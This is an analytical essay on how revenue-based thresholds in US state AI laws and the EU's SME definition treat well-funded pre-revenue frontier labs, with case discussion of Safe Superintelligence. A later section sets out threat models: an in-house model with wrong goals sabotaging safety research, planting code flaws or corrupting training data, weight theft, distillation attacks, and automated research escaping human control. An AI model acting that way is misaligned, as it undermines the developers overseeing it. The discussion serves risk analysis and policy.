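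New York's revision mattered more to these labs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the RAISE Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The law firm Wiley gives the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. By then, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, lawmakers had reportedly agreed to approve her requested changes when they returned in January. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

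A pre-revenue lab can exceed a compute-cost threshold but not a revenue threshold. If Larkspur spends $150 million of its investors' money on a training run, it is over New York's old $100 million compute-cost threshold but far below the new $500 million revenue threshold. The old test also had a gap, since a run just above 10^26 operations may now cost slightly less than $100 million. The original act would not have covered such a run, whereas the amended act at least gives its developer the lighter duties. On balance, though, the amendment favoured labs that spend heavily and sell little, because it moved them out of the group the law was mainly written to regulate and into one with few duties.

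Illinois then made the revenue threshold more important by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 is the first American law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. An auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. A lab below the threshold avoids mostly paperwork in California, but in Illinois it also avoids an independent check on whether it does what it has promised.

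### The case against the exemption

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. His warning was about small models, which large companies can also build, but his objection was that the bill used cost and scale as proxies for danger. SB 53, which he signed a year later, added another proxy, the $500 million revenue test.

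The newsletter Out of Control objects to the exemption, arguing that a model is not safer just because a lean startup trained it. It points out that about 9,100 American firms have more than $500 million in sales. Hardly any of them could train a frontier model, whereas a company that has passed 10^26 operations has shown that it can, whatever its revenue.

In July 2026, Anthropic was pressing states for tougher laws, arguing that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Critics suspected it of trying to burden its competitors. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED's Maxwell Zeff that the rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and said, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold."

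Zeff disagreed, naming Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, a French developer, as companies that had each raised billions and could arguably meet the threshold soon. But money from investors does not count towards it. SSI has no sales, and nothing public suggests that Thinking Machines is near $500 million in revenue. Fernandez was probably right that few startups will reach the threshold, but Zeff's examples show why that is a problem. These companies may soon be able to build the kind of AI the laws address, yet they would face only the lighter rules.

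Zeff thought Anthropic could make a better argument: any company big enough to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same. Fernandez came close to this position when they discussed open-weight models. He told Zeff that what matters is a model's capabilities, and that state frameworks should cover models once those capabilities reach a certain level. That principle is hard to reconcile with an exemption based on sales.

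### The case for it

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended such exemptions as a way to protect competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his reply to the charge that AI regulation serves the companies already in the lead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and as evidence he cited exemptions for companies with revenue, or spending, below a certain level. A revenue exemption protects a lab like Larkspur, but a spending exemption probably would not.

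The worry about competition is reasonable. A handful of companies lead the field, and rules that only they can comfortably follow would help them keep that lead. A lab with billions in the bank would spend very little of its budget on compliance, but it may have few staff to spare. SSI has about 50 employees, so a team of five working on frameworks, reports and audits would be a tenth of its staff. The founders would also have to commit publicly to a safety plan for models they have not yet designed, with a possible fine of a million dollars for each departure from it. These demands might persuade a few researchers to join an established lab instead of starting a new one.

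How much this should matter depends on which duties are at stake. An annual outside audit takes a good deal of senior staff's time. A short confidential summary every three months takes much less and reveals nothing to competitors. Only Illinois requires the audit, but all three states limit even the summary requirement to companies above the revenue threshold. Legislators could instead have given every frontier developer the lighter duties and kept the more demanding ones for companies with large sales.

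Defenders can also point out that the exemption is partial. Every frontier developer has to report incidents and describe its released models, and legislators can add to those duties if small labs turn out to be dangerous. California's legislature took this view when it left models from smaller companies to future legislation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the law's limited scope, provided that California keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as new firms become more capable. Anthropic expressed a similar reservation about the compute test when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point that may miss some powerful models.

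Waiting for evidence that smaller companies have become dangerous before regulating them is sensible if officials will get that evidence in time. The exemption makes that less likely, because the labs it covers do not have to report on their internal models and appear on no public list. This objection seems to me stronger than the one about lean startups, because it holds even if today's small labs pose little risk.

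### Can the definition change?

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department asked for public comments by 1 June 2026. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, listed no recommendation as of August 2026.

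The department has good reason to look at revenue, since a lab with several billion dollars is "well-resourced" in any ordinary sense. Outsiders also struggle to verify the revenue of private companies. For example, there is no published figure for Thinking Machines.

The department can recommend changes to the definition, but only the legislature can make them, because the September 2025 amendments removed the attorney general's power to change it by regulation. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

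New York may be able to move faster because it might not need a new law. Its new office cannot change the definition of a large frontier developer, but the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and that clause does not mention size. If the courts accepted a broad reading of the clause, the office could ask a frontier developer with no revenue for its safety plans.

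## Can a lab with billions in the bank be a small company under EU law?

A lab with 50 employees, no sales and €2 billion in cash meets EU law's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME). Under the EU's AI Act, SMEs get simpler paperwork, lower fees and lower maximum fines. But the Act's main duties for the most capable models depend on the model rather than the company, so misclassifying a lab does less damage in the EU than in California, New York or Illinois.

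### One limit or the other

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation concerning the definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003/361/EC) defines a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. Turnover is revenue without value added tax, and the balance sheet total is the value of everything a company owns, including its cash.

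The lab passes the staff test with 50 employees and the turnover test with no sales. Its €2 billion balance sheet is more than 46 times the limit, but a company must stay within only one of the two financial limits. If the Commission had required both, the lab would count as a large company.

The classes within the SME category work the same way.

| Class | Staff | Turnover limit | Balance sheet limit | Staff with which a lab with no turnover and €2 billion qualifies |
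|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | €2 million | €2 million | 1 to 9 |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | €10 million | €10 million | 10 to 49 |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | €50 million | €43 million | 50 to 249 |

Headcount alone decides the class of a lab with no revenue. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff, so a lab with exactly 50 is medium-sized. Staff are counted in full-time years, so an employee who worked half the year counts as half a person. If 40 of the 50 worked all year and the other ten joined on 1 July, the lab has a headcount of 45 and is a small enterprise. A lab with nine researchers and €2 billion would be a microenterprise.

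The European Commission had wholesalers and shops in mind when it let companies meet either the turnover limit or the balance sheet limit. Companies that buy and resell goods have high turnover for their size, so a turnover limit alone would make them look bigger than they are. A wholesaler with 60 staff, €90 million in sales and €15 million in assets is an SME because its balance sheet is small. The Commission described the balance sheet total as reflecting "the overall wealth of a business". But a pre-revenue lab passes the financial test however wealthy it is, because it has no turnover.

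The European Commission used the same wording again in its March 2026 *Recommendation on the definition of innovative enterprises, innovative startups and innovative scaleups*, which is meant for support programmes and does not change the AI Act. The recommendation defines an innovative startup as an independent, research-heavy company less than ten years old, with fewer than 100 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A scaleup must have turnover or a balance sheet above €10 million and be growing by more than 20 percent a year.

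The Commission wanted startups and scaleups to be separate groups, but a fast-growing lab with €2 billion and no sales is a startup by turnover and a scaleup by balance sheet. The Commission did consider companies that take years to earn anything, citing "delayed revenue generation" as a reason for the ten-year age limit, but it seems to have assumed they would be short of money.

### Adding in the owners

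The 2003 Recommendation also takes ownership into account, so that a subsidiary of a giant company does not qualify as small. If another company holds 25 percent or more of a company's capital or votes, the two are "partner enterprises", and the company must add a proportional share of the other's staff, turnover and assets to its own. If the other company controls it, for example through a majority of votes or the right to appoint most of the board, the two are "linked enterprises", and it must add the full amounts.

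Suppose a chipmaker with 40,000 employees buys a quarter of the lab, which has 50. The lab must then count a quarter of the chipmaker's employees, or 10,000 people, along with its own, and it stops being an SME. If the chipmaker buys 24 percent instead, the lab counts only its own 50 employees.

As an exception, a venture capital fund can hold 25 percent or more of a company without counting as its partner, provided the fund does not control the company. The Commission presumes that such a fund has no dominant influence if it stays out of management. The same exception covers universities, institutional investors and public investment corporations. It also covers "business angels", wealthy individuals who regularly back new companies, but only if their total investment in the company is below €1.25 million. Venture funds have no such cap, so a fund could pay €1 billion for 40 percent of a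 lab and the lab would still count only its own staff and sales.

The exception exists to encourage people to invest in small companies. Without it, an ordinary startup could lose its SME status by finding a large investor. But it treats a startup that has raised €2 billion the same as one that has raised €2 million.

Nvidia is not a venture fund, so the exception probably would not cover its stakes in SSI and Thinking Machines. SSI may not need the exception, because Nvidia bought less than 16 percent of it if it paid the reported $5 billion at a valuation no lower than the $32 billion of March 2025. The investors who put about $1 billion into AMI Labs together received about 22 percent of it, so none of them could have reached 25 percent through that round alone. SSI and AMI Labs therefore look independent on the published figures, although earlier shareholdings could change that.

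The definition doesn't require a company to be European. SSI, which has a few dozen employees and no revenue, would probably qualify as a small or medium-sized enterprise if it brought a model to the EU. AMI Labs would too if it has fewer than 250 staff and little revenue, but neither figure is public.

### Staying an SME while growing

A company loses its status only after it exceeds the limits in two consecutive accounting years, and the change takes effect when it closes the second year's accounts. This prevents companies from switching back and forth because of one unusual year.

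The two-year rule can long delay a lab's loss of SME status. Suppose Larkspur's revenue again grows tenfold every year from 2026, while its staff stays below 250. Its balance sheet is over the limit throughout, so it stops being an SME only if its revenue also exceeds the €50 million limit for two years in a row. That happens in 2028, when revenue is about $400 million, and 2029, when it is about $4 billion. Larkspur therefore remains an SME until it closes its 2029 accounts. Under the American laws, it would become a large frontier developer at almost the same time, on 1 January 2030.

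Hiring would probably end Larkspur's status sooner. If the company grew from 90 employees to an average of 300 in 2027 and stayed there, it would lose its status when it closed its 2028 accounts.

A new company has no accounts yet, so it uses an honest estimate made during its first financial year. A lab that has just raised €2 billion and plans to sell nothing can estimate its turnover at zero and be an SME from the start. It needs no special permission or legal structure to qualify. Companies can declare their own status, subject to later checks by the authorities.

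### What the status is worth under the AI Act

The AI Act gave SMEs special treatment but did not define them until July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the definition from the 2003 Recommendation and came into force on 27 July.

The new definition cites only the article of the Recommendation that sets the staff and financial limits, while the ownership rules are in later articles. A subsidiary of a large company might therefore argue that the ownership rules do not apply. That argument would probably fail because, according to the omnibus's preamble, the definition should match the Recommendation's whole annex.

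Most of the benefits concern "high-risk" AI systems, products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing credit. Companies that make them must write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping the product safe and reliable. An SME can use a simplified form for the documentation. It can also simplify parts of its quality management, but only if it has no partner or linked enterprises. If a product needs an outside check before sale, the Act requires lower fees for SMEs, in proportion to their size.

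These concessions do little for a frontier lab that sells access to a general-purpose model and leaves the hiring software to its customers. They also have little effect for now, because the omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The limits on fines could matter more.

### Seven percent of nothing

For most companies, the AI Act sets the maximum fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. SMEs get whichever is lower. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the maximum for banned uses of AI at €35 million or 7 percent of the previous year's turnover. With turnover T, the two rules are

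ordinary maximum = the higher of €35 million and 0.07 × T

SME maximum = the lower of €35 million and 0.07 × T

When turnover is zero, the ordinary maximum fine is €35 million and the SME maximum is zero. Read literally, the Act would allow no fine on a lab with €2 billion in the bank, even for a prohibited practice.

A court might refuse to read the Act as setting a maximum fine of zero for a lab with no turnover. The Act requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a fine of zero would not be dissuasive. The judges could hold that a percentage of turnover only makes sense for a company that has some, and apply the fixed sum when it has none. But then a lab with no sales could face a fine of €35 million, while one with sales of €1 million could face at most €70,000. To avoid this anomaly, the judges would also have to disregard the percentage for companies with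 low turnover, which are the companies the legislature wrote the rule for. Fixing the problem properly would probably require amending the Act.

The same problem arises when a lab has a little revenue. With $4 million in sales, Larkspur would face a maximum fine of $280,000 for a banned practice. It spends $1.2 billion a year, or about $3.3 million a day, so the fine would equal about two hours of spending.

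The SME rule makes sense for the companies it was written for. The Act requires governments to consider the "economic viability" of SMEs when imposing penalties, and a €35 million fine would bankrupt most SMEs but take less than 2 percent of the lab's cash.

The omnibus repeated the problem when it gave a new power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act. The office can now impose daily penalties on companies that refuse an inspection or ignore an order about certain AI systems, including assistants built on the company's own general-purpose model. The maximum is 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. If "income" includes interest, a lab earning 3 percent on €2 billion would have an average daily income of about €164,000 and could face a penalty of up to about €8,200 a day. If interest does not count, the maximum for a lab with no sales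 may again be zero.

Besides fining a lab, authorities can order it to correct a product or withdraw the product from the market, and the AI Office can charge the lab for an investigation that finds a breach. For a lab that hopes to sell in Europe one day, losing access to the market would probably hurt more than a fine.

### The rules for models

A lab with no revenue can still be fined up to €15 million for breaching the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have a separate penalty rule, Article 101, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 has no SME exception, and the one in Article 99 covers only "each fine referred to in this Article".

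| Breach | Ordinary company, no turnover | SME, no turnover (literal reading) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | €35 million | Zero |
| Most other duties for AI systems | €15 million | Zero |
| False information to authorities about AI systems | €7.5 million | Zero |
| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million | €15 million |

A lab that trains a model and builds a chatbot on it can come under both penalty rules. Article 101 applies to its duties for the model, and Article 99 applies to its duties for the chatbot, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

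The Act's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as their abilities, training data and number of users. Neither route depends on the developer's revenue or headcount.

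A developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply regardless of the company's size. Inkling is probably just over the EU's compute threshold, so if Thinking Machines offers it in the EU, the lab may well have the full set of duties even if it is an SME.

A fine of €15 million is still a weak threat to a well-funded lab, since it is only 0.75 percent of the money held by a lab with €2 billion in the bank. Even without an SME exception, €15 million is the maximum fine for any company with turnover below €500 million, while a competitor with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million for the same breach. The Commission can, however, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which works better for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than for one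 whose weights people have already downloaded.

A lab can also avoid the duties by not placing its model on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models made and used solely for scientific research. SSI has released nothing, so for now these exclusions matter more to it than its size or whether the EU has a revenue test.

### What the Code of Practice allows

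Developers can show that they meet the model duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which is meant for developers of models with systemic risk, says that SMEs may need simpler ways to comply, such as relief from some reporting. SMEs can also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. The chapter does not excuse them from assessing their models or reducing the risks.

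Following the Code does not guarantee compliance because, according to the European Union's omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has met its duties. The AI Office can therefore investigate beyond what a lab puts in its simplified reports.

Relief from reporting is the SME concession most relevant to catastrophic risk. A lab with 40 staff might reasonably ask to write shorter reports, and the AI Office might reasonably agree if the lab has one model and few users. But if the Office agreed just because the lab meets the SME definition, it would know less about a developer that can afford to write fuller reports. The Code leaves room for judgment, so the Office need not decide by the definition alone.

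### The small mid-cap class

The omnibus also extended some SME benefits to a new class, the "small mid-cap", as defined in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025). A small mid-cap is too big to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to the recommendation's preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), a company fails the financial test only if it exceeds both limits.

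A pre-revenue lab can therefore grow to three times the staff limit for SMEs and keep many of their benefits. With 600 employees, no turnover and €10 billion in cash, it can still use simplified documents for high-risk systems. For most breaches that concern AI systems, it also faces the lower of the two maximum fines, which again may be zero. But small mid-caps face the higher maximum for banned uses of AI, so the lab could be fined up to €35 million.

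The new small mid-cap class also has more lenient rules for companies owned by investment funds. Under the 2003 rules, a lab majority-owned by a venture fund is linked to that fund and may have to add the figures of other companies the fund controls to its own. The small mid-cap definition ignores such links if the fund and its companies keep separate accounts and the fund plans from the outset to sell its stake. A lab with 50 staff could therefore be disqualified as an SME because of its owner but still qualify as a small mid-cap.

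The limits may soon rise in other laws. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* explains that lawmakers want to avoid a "cliff-edge", a sudden increase in duties when a company outgrows the SME class. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on limits of fewer than 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or a €172 million balance sheet, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. The Parliament approved the package in November. It still needed formal approval from the Council, which represents national governments, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026).

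That package, Omnibus IV, changes laws on subjects such as data protection, batteries and capital markets. The AI Act refers to the Commission's 2025 definition, so the higher limits should not apply to AI developers unless the EU also changes that definition or the Act.

### Why the EU keeps one definition

The simplest way to exclude rich labs would be to replace "either" with "both" in the 2003 Recommendation, but that would affect far more than AI. According to figures on EUbusiness, about 25.8 million of Europe's 25.85 million companies have fewer than 250 workers. Many wholesalers with high sales and few assets would lose grants, loans and exemptions under other laws because of a change aimed at a handful of AI labs.

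A shared definition also saves companies from proving their size in a different way for each programme. In 2003, the European Commission warned that separate definitions could lead the EU to support one group of companies and national governments another, and could distort competition. It asked that all new EU laws using the term SME refer to the same text. The Commission gave similar reasons when it created the small mid-cap class.

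But the Commission also wrote that the benefits should go only to companies that "really need the advantages". A lab with €2 billion does not need a lower maximum fine. Wanting one definition is a good reason to leave the Recommendation alone, but individual laws can still give some SMEs fewer benefits than others.

The AI Act already departs from that principle. It allows simplified quality management only for SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, a condition that the standard SME definition doesn't include. Legislators could also add a condition to the rule on fines, for instance by denying the lower maximum to companies that develop models with systemic risk. Those developers already have to notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, so officials would know who they are and other small companies would have no extra paperwork.

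## Does a lab that ships no products pose less catastrophic risk?

A lab with no products has no customers who could misuse its models, which is a real safeguard until the first release. But having no products does little to prevent a dangerous model from being stolen, causing damage from inside the company, or helping to build more dangerous successors, any of which could lead to catastrophe. These risks stay small while the lab's models are weak, and no pre-revenue lab has yet shown a model that leads the field. However, the revenue test would still exempt a lab that built one, even though the risks would then be greater.

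### Which routes need a product?

| Route to catastrophe | What it takes | What changes if the lab sells nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A dangerous model that outsiders can use | The route closes until release |
| Theft of the model's weights | A dangerous model on a computer that someone can break into | Thieves have fewer ways in, but the lab may have fewer guards |
| Harm from a model used in-house | A dangerous model with access to the lab's own systems | Very little |
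| Automated AI research | A model that is good at AI research, and chips to run it on | More chips are free for it |
| Sudden first release | A long gap between what the lab has and what the public has seen | The gap can grow for years |

Misuse depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose one person in ten million would seriously try to build a weapon with a model's help. A service with a billion users would have about 100 such people, while the chance that a lab with 50 employees has even one is about 1 in 200,000. An insider is more dangerous than a customer, because researchers can often use a model without the public version's safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes misuse by insiders among the risks of in-house models. Even so, so few people have access at a small lab that misuse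 almost disappears as a source of catastrophic risk.

A thief needs only a copy of the weights, whether or not the lab sells access to the model. Inkling, the Thinking Machines model with 975 billion parameters, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable hard drive. Selling access does create another way to copy a model, which a lab without customers avoids. In a distillation attack, outsiders send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal written mainly for the federal government, Anthropic wants developers to monitor for such attacks.

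The lab is no safer against ordinary theft. Anthropic warns that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", and it wants developers to protect the weights, the training systems and any access they give to partners from their own staff as well as outsiders. A small lab has fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to bribe, but also fewer to run its defences. There is no public evidence of how well SSI protects its models. The concern that SSI's security is weak rests only on the company's size, and a company this secretive about its research may guard it well.

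A model used in-house becomes dangerous through the access employees give it. To do useful work, it needs to read and change the lab's code, run experiments and prepare training data. Charnock and colleagues call these "privileged tasks". Even if the lab has no customers, a model that had picked up the wrong goals, or that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the next model's training data.

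Having few staff makes such a model harder to supervise. Suppose Larkspur trains its model on 13,000 GB300 chips, about the number it would need to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. When the run ends, Larkspur can use all of those chips to run the finished model, whereas a company with many customers would have to reserve a large share for them. If each copy occupies eight chips, Larkspur can run about 1,600 copies at once, or 18 for each of its 90 employees. No employee could read everything that 18 copies running around the clock produced, so Larkspur would have to rely on automatic monitoring, which someone has to build and test.

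Automated AI research worries many researchers more than any single accident, because each model can help to produce a better one. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) summarizes the fear that capabilities could grow so quickly that people could no longer understand, audit or control the result. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the public should care about internal models even if every released model is safe, since internal use is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it". A company's decisions about its internal models determine what it can release later, and how soon.

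### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

When Ilya Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, he ruled out building other products before superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* He said he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety, not content moderation. On its website, SSI calls itself a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product" and says its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. It also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

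SSI has no launch dates to meet, so it can test a model for as long as it likes, while a lab with customers may cut testing short to keep up with its competitors' releases. But no customer or regulator makes SSI use that time well. It still answers to investors, and Globes reported in August 2026 that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

Sutskever had by then become less sure of the plan. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, and he answered "Maybe." He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race, but he gave two reasons the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for an AI that learns as well as a person), and he saw value in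 having the most powerful AI out in the world, because he argued that seeing a powerful AI at work persuades people far more than reading an essay about one.

Patel also argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first. Later in the interview, he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans.

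So far SSI hasn't visibly done so. The July announcement of NVIDIA's investment, made jointly with SSI, still described SSI as a straight-shot lab (NVIDIA, 2026). As of 14 November 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) had found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in SSI's 29 months of existence. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) put the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 8 percent, and the chance that SSI shows nothing before the end of 2028 at 42 percent. It dates the interview with Patel to July 2026, which makes the softer line look as if it accompanied the NVIDIA deal, but Sutskever had taken that line eight months earlier.

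### Testing in private and learning in public

A lab that released a powerful model after a long silence would leave everyone else little time to prepare. When a developer releases weaker models along the way, software companies can repair the kinds of flaws those models find, and officials can see which abilities are growing. Even announcing a model's abilities before its release helps, as Anthropic did when it disclosed a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model. SSI could do the same, but its habits so far suggest it would not.

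Patel's examples support gradual release better for harms that can be fixed after they appear, such as a Linux bug that crashes a few thousand computers, than for harms that can't be recalled, such as a spreading pathogen. For the worst kinds of misuse, testing before release matters more than learning from users, and a lab without products can do plenty of it with a small group of outside experts. It would still miss the odd failures that appear only when millions of people try things no tester thought of.

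Private testing is less useful if the model keeps learning after release, as Sutskever expects SSI's to do. He compared such a system to a bright, eager 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet and learns each job by doing it. A model that knew too little biology to be dangerous when the lab tested it might learn more on the job. Patel raised the possibility that thousands of copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they knew, which would amount to superintelligence even if no copy ever worked on improving AI. However long it tested such a model before the first sale, a careful developer would have to keep testing it for as long as people used it.

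Outsiders also find problems that a lab's own staff overlook. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found flaws in unpublished safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the findings helped strengthen those safeguards. These cases come from companies with large safety teams. They don't show how secure a small lab is, but outsiders would probably find problems at a lab with a few dozen staff too.

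Nvidia is the only outsider publicly reported to have looked closely at SSI's work in 2026. It invested after what the joint announcement called "rare access" to SSI's research, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia said SSI had reached significant research milestones. Nvidia, as an investor and supplier, was judging whether the research was worth money. SSI may also have invited safety testers in private, but it has not said so.

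### How much computing goes to research

SSI has much less computing power than the leading labs, which should make it less dangerous, but Sutskever has argued that the gap is smaller than it appears. He told Patel that SSI had $3 billion in funding at the time and conceded that other labs were raising much more. But he said those labs use much of their computing for inference, which means running finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and some of their research goes into product features. After subtracting all this, he said, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

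Patel objected that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. SSI had raised $3 billion in total. If SSI had spread that over three years and spent all of it on computing, OpenAI would still have outspent it on experiments by five or six to one. Sutskever replied that his rivals' research is fragmented because they have more kinds of models and more lines of work to fund. If OpenAI divided its experiment budget equally among six lines of research, each would have had about as much as all of SSI. The gap may therefore be smaller than it looks, but how much smaller is unknown because OpenAI's actual division of its budget is not public.

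Sutskever also argued from history that testing a new idea may not need the largest computers in the world. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the current era of AI, on two graphics chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models now use, took no more than 64 chips of the 2017 generation. He accepted that more computing helps in building the best possible system, especially when every company uses the same methods.

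Limited computing power makes a lab less likely to catch up with the leaders by copying them. It offers less reassurance about a lab that is looking for a different method, as SSI says it is. If SSI found one, it could go from a promising small experiment to a dangerous model in a single large training run.

SSI may not be short of computing for long, either. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will have 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028. Allowing 2 kilowatts for each GB300 chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, that would power about 145,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, so the time to reach the American states' threshold would be

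10^26 ÷ (145,000 × 10^15) ≈ 690,000 seconds,

or eight days. The newer Vera Rubin chips that SSI is getting should do it faster. A lab with customers could use the same number of chips for training only by leaving the customers without service. The forecast may be wrong by a wide margin, and FutureSearch does not expect SSI to have a frontier-class model until about April 2031. Still, "less computing" describes SSI in 2025 better than it is likely to describe SSI in 2028.

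### What the large labs do with unreleased models

Leading developers routinely use their strongest models in-house before releasing them. The evidence comes mostly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Drawing on these cards, Pistillo finds that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stage of training, and the number of employees using the model grew over time. It also made substantial internal use of Opus 4.7 before release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

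Anthropic's Mythos Preview provides the best number. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and its staff became four times as productive on average. That does not mean Anthropic's research as a whole moved four times as fast, because researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish. If a share *s* of a project's time goes to work that staff now do four times as quickly, the whole project speeds up by

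1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ 4).

If a model makes some of a project's work four times as fast, a project that spends half its time on that work goes 1.6 times as fast overall, and one that spends nine tenths of its time on it goes 3.1 times as fast. A lab without customers can give all its chips to experiments, which shortens the wait for results, so it might gain more from the same model than a lab that has to serve the public.

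All these figures come from companies with thousands of employees, and some may not apply to a lab like SSI. A large company may have far more routine engineering to hand to a model than a few dozen researchers working on a new method. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before a planned product launch, but SSI has no launch to plan for, so it could keep a model internal for years. However, a small lab can automate some of its work before it has a frontier model of its own, by buying coding help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

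The large labs may come to resemble SSI in this respect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and others, predicts that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them, and explains why competition may lead companies to cut back on public releases. A company whose best model gives it a lead in research has a reason not to release it. If companies did cut back, outsiders would learn less and less from product launches about who had the most dangerous models.

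### "Use" in America, "the market" in Europe

The American state laws cover the danger from unreleased models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The first three terms include training a model, keeping its weights on a server and using it in-house, even if the developer never releases it. All the routes in the table above fit that definition. The gap for pre-revenue labs comes from the duty to assess and report on in-house use, which the laws impose only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

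Even for those developers, SB 53 does not specify what the reports on internal use should contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they cover, among other things, which tasks the models do, how long they usually work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. A lab with 50 people could probably cover these in a few pages. Stress-testing its safeguards and running regular capability tests would be harder, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they propose take a lot of computing and careful work.

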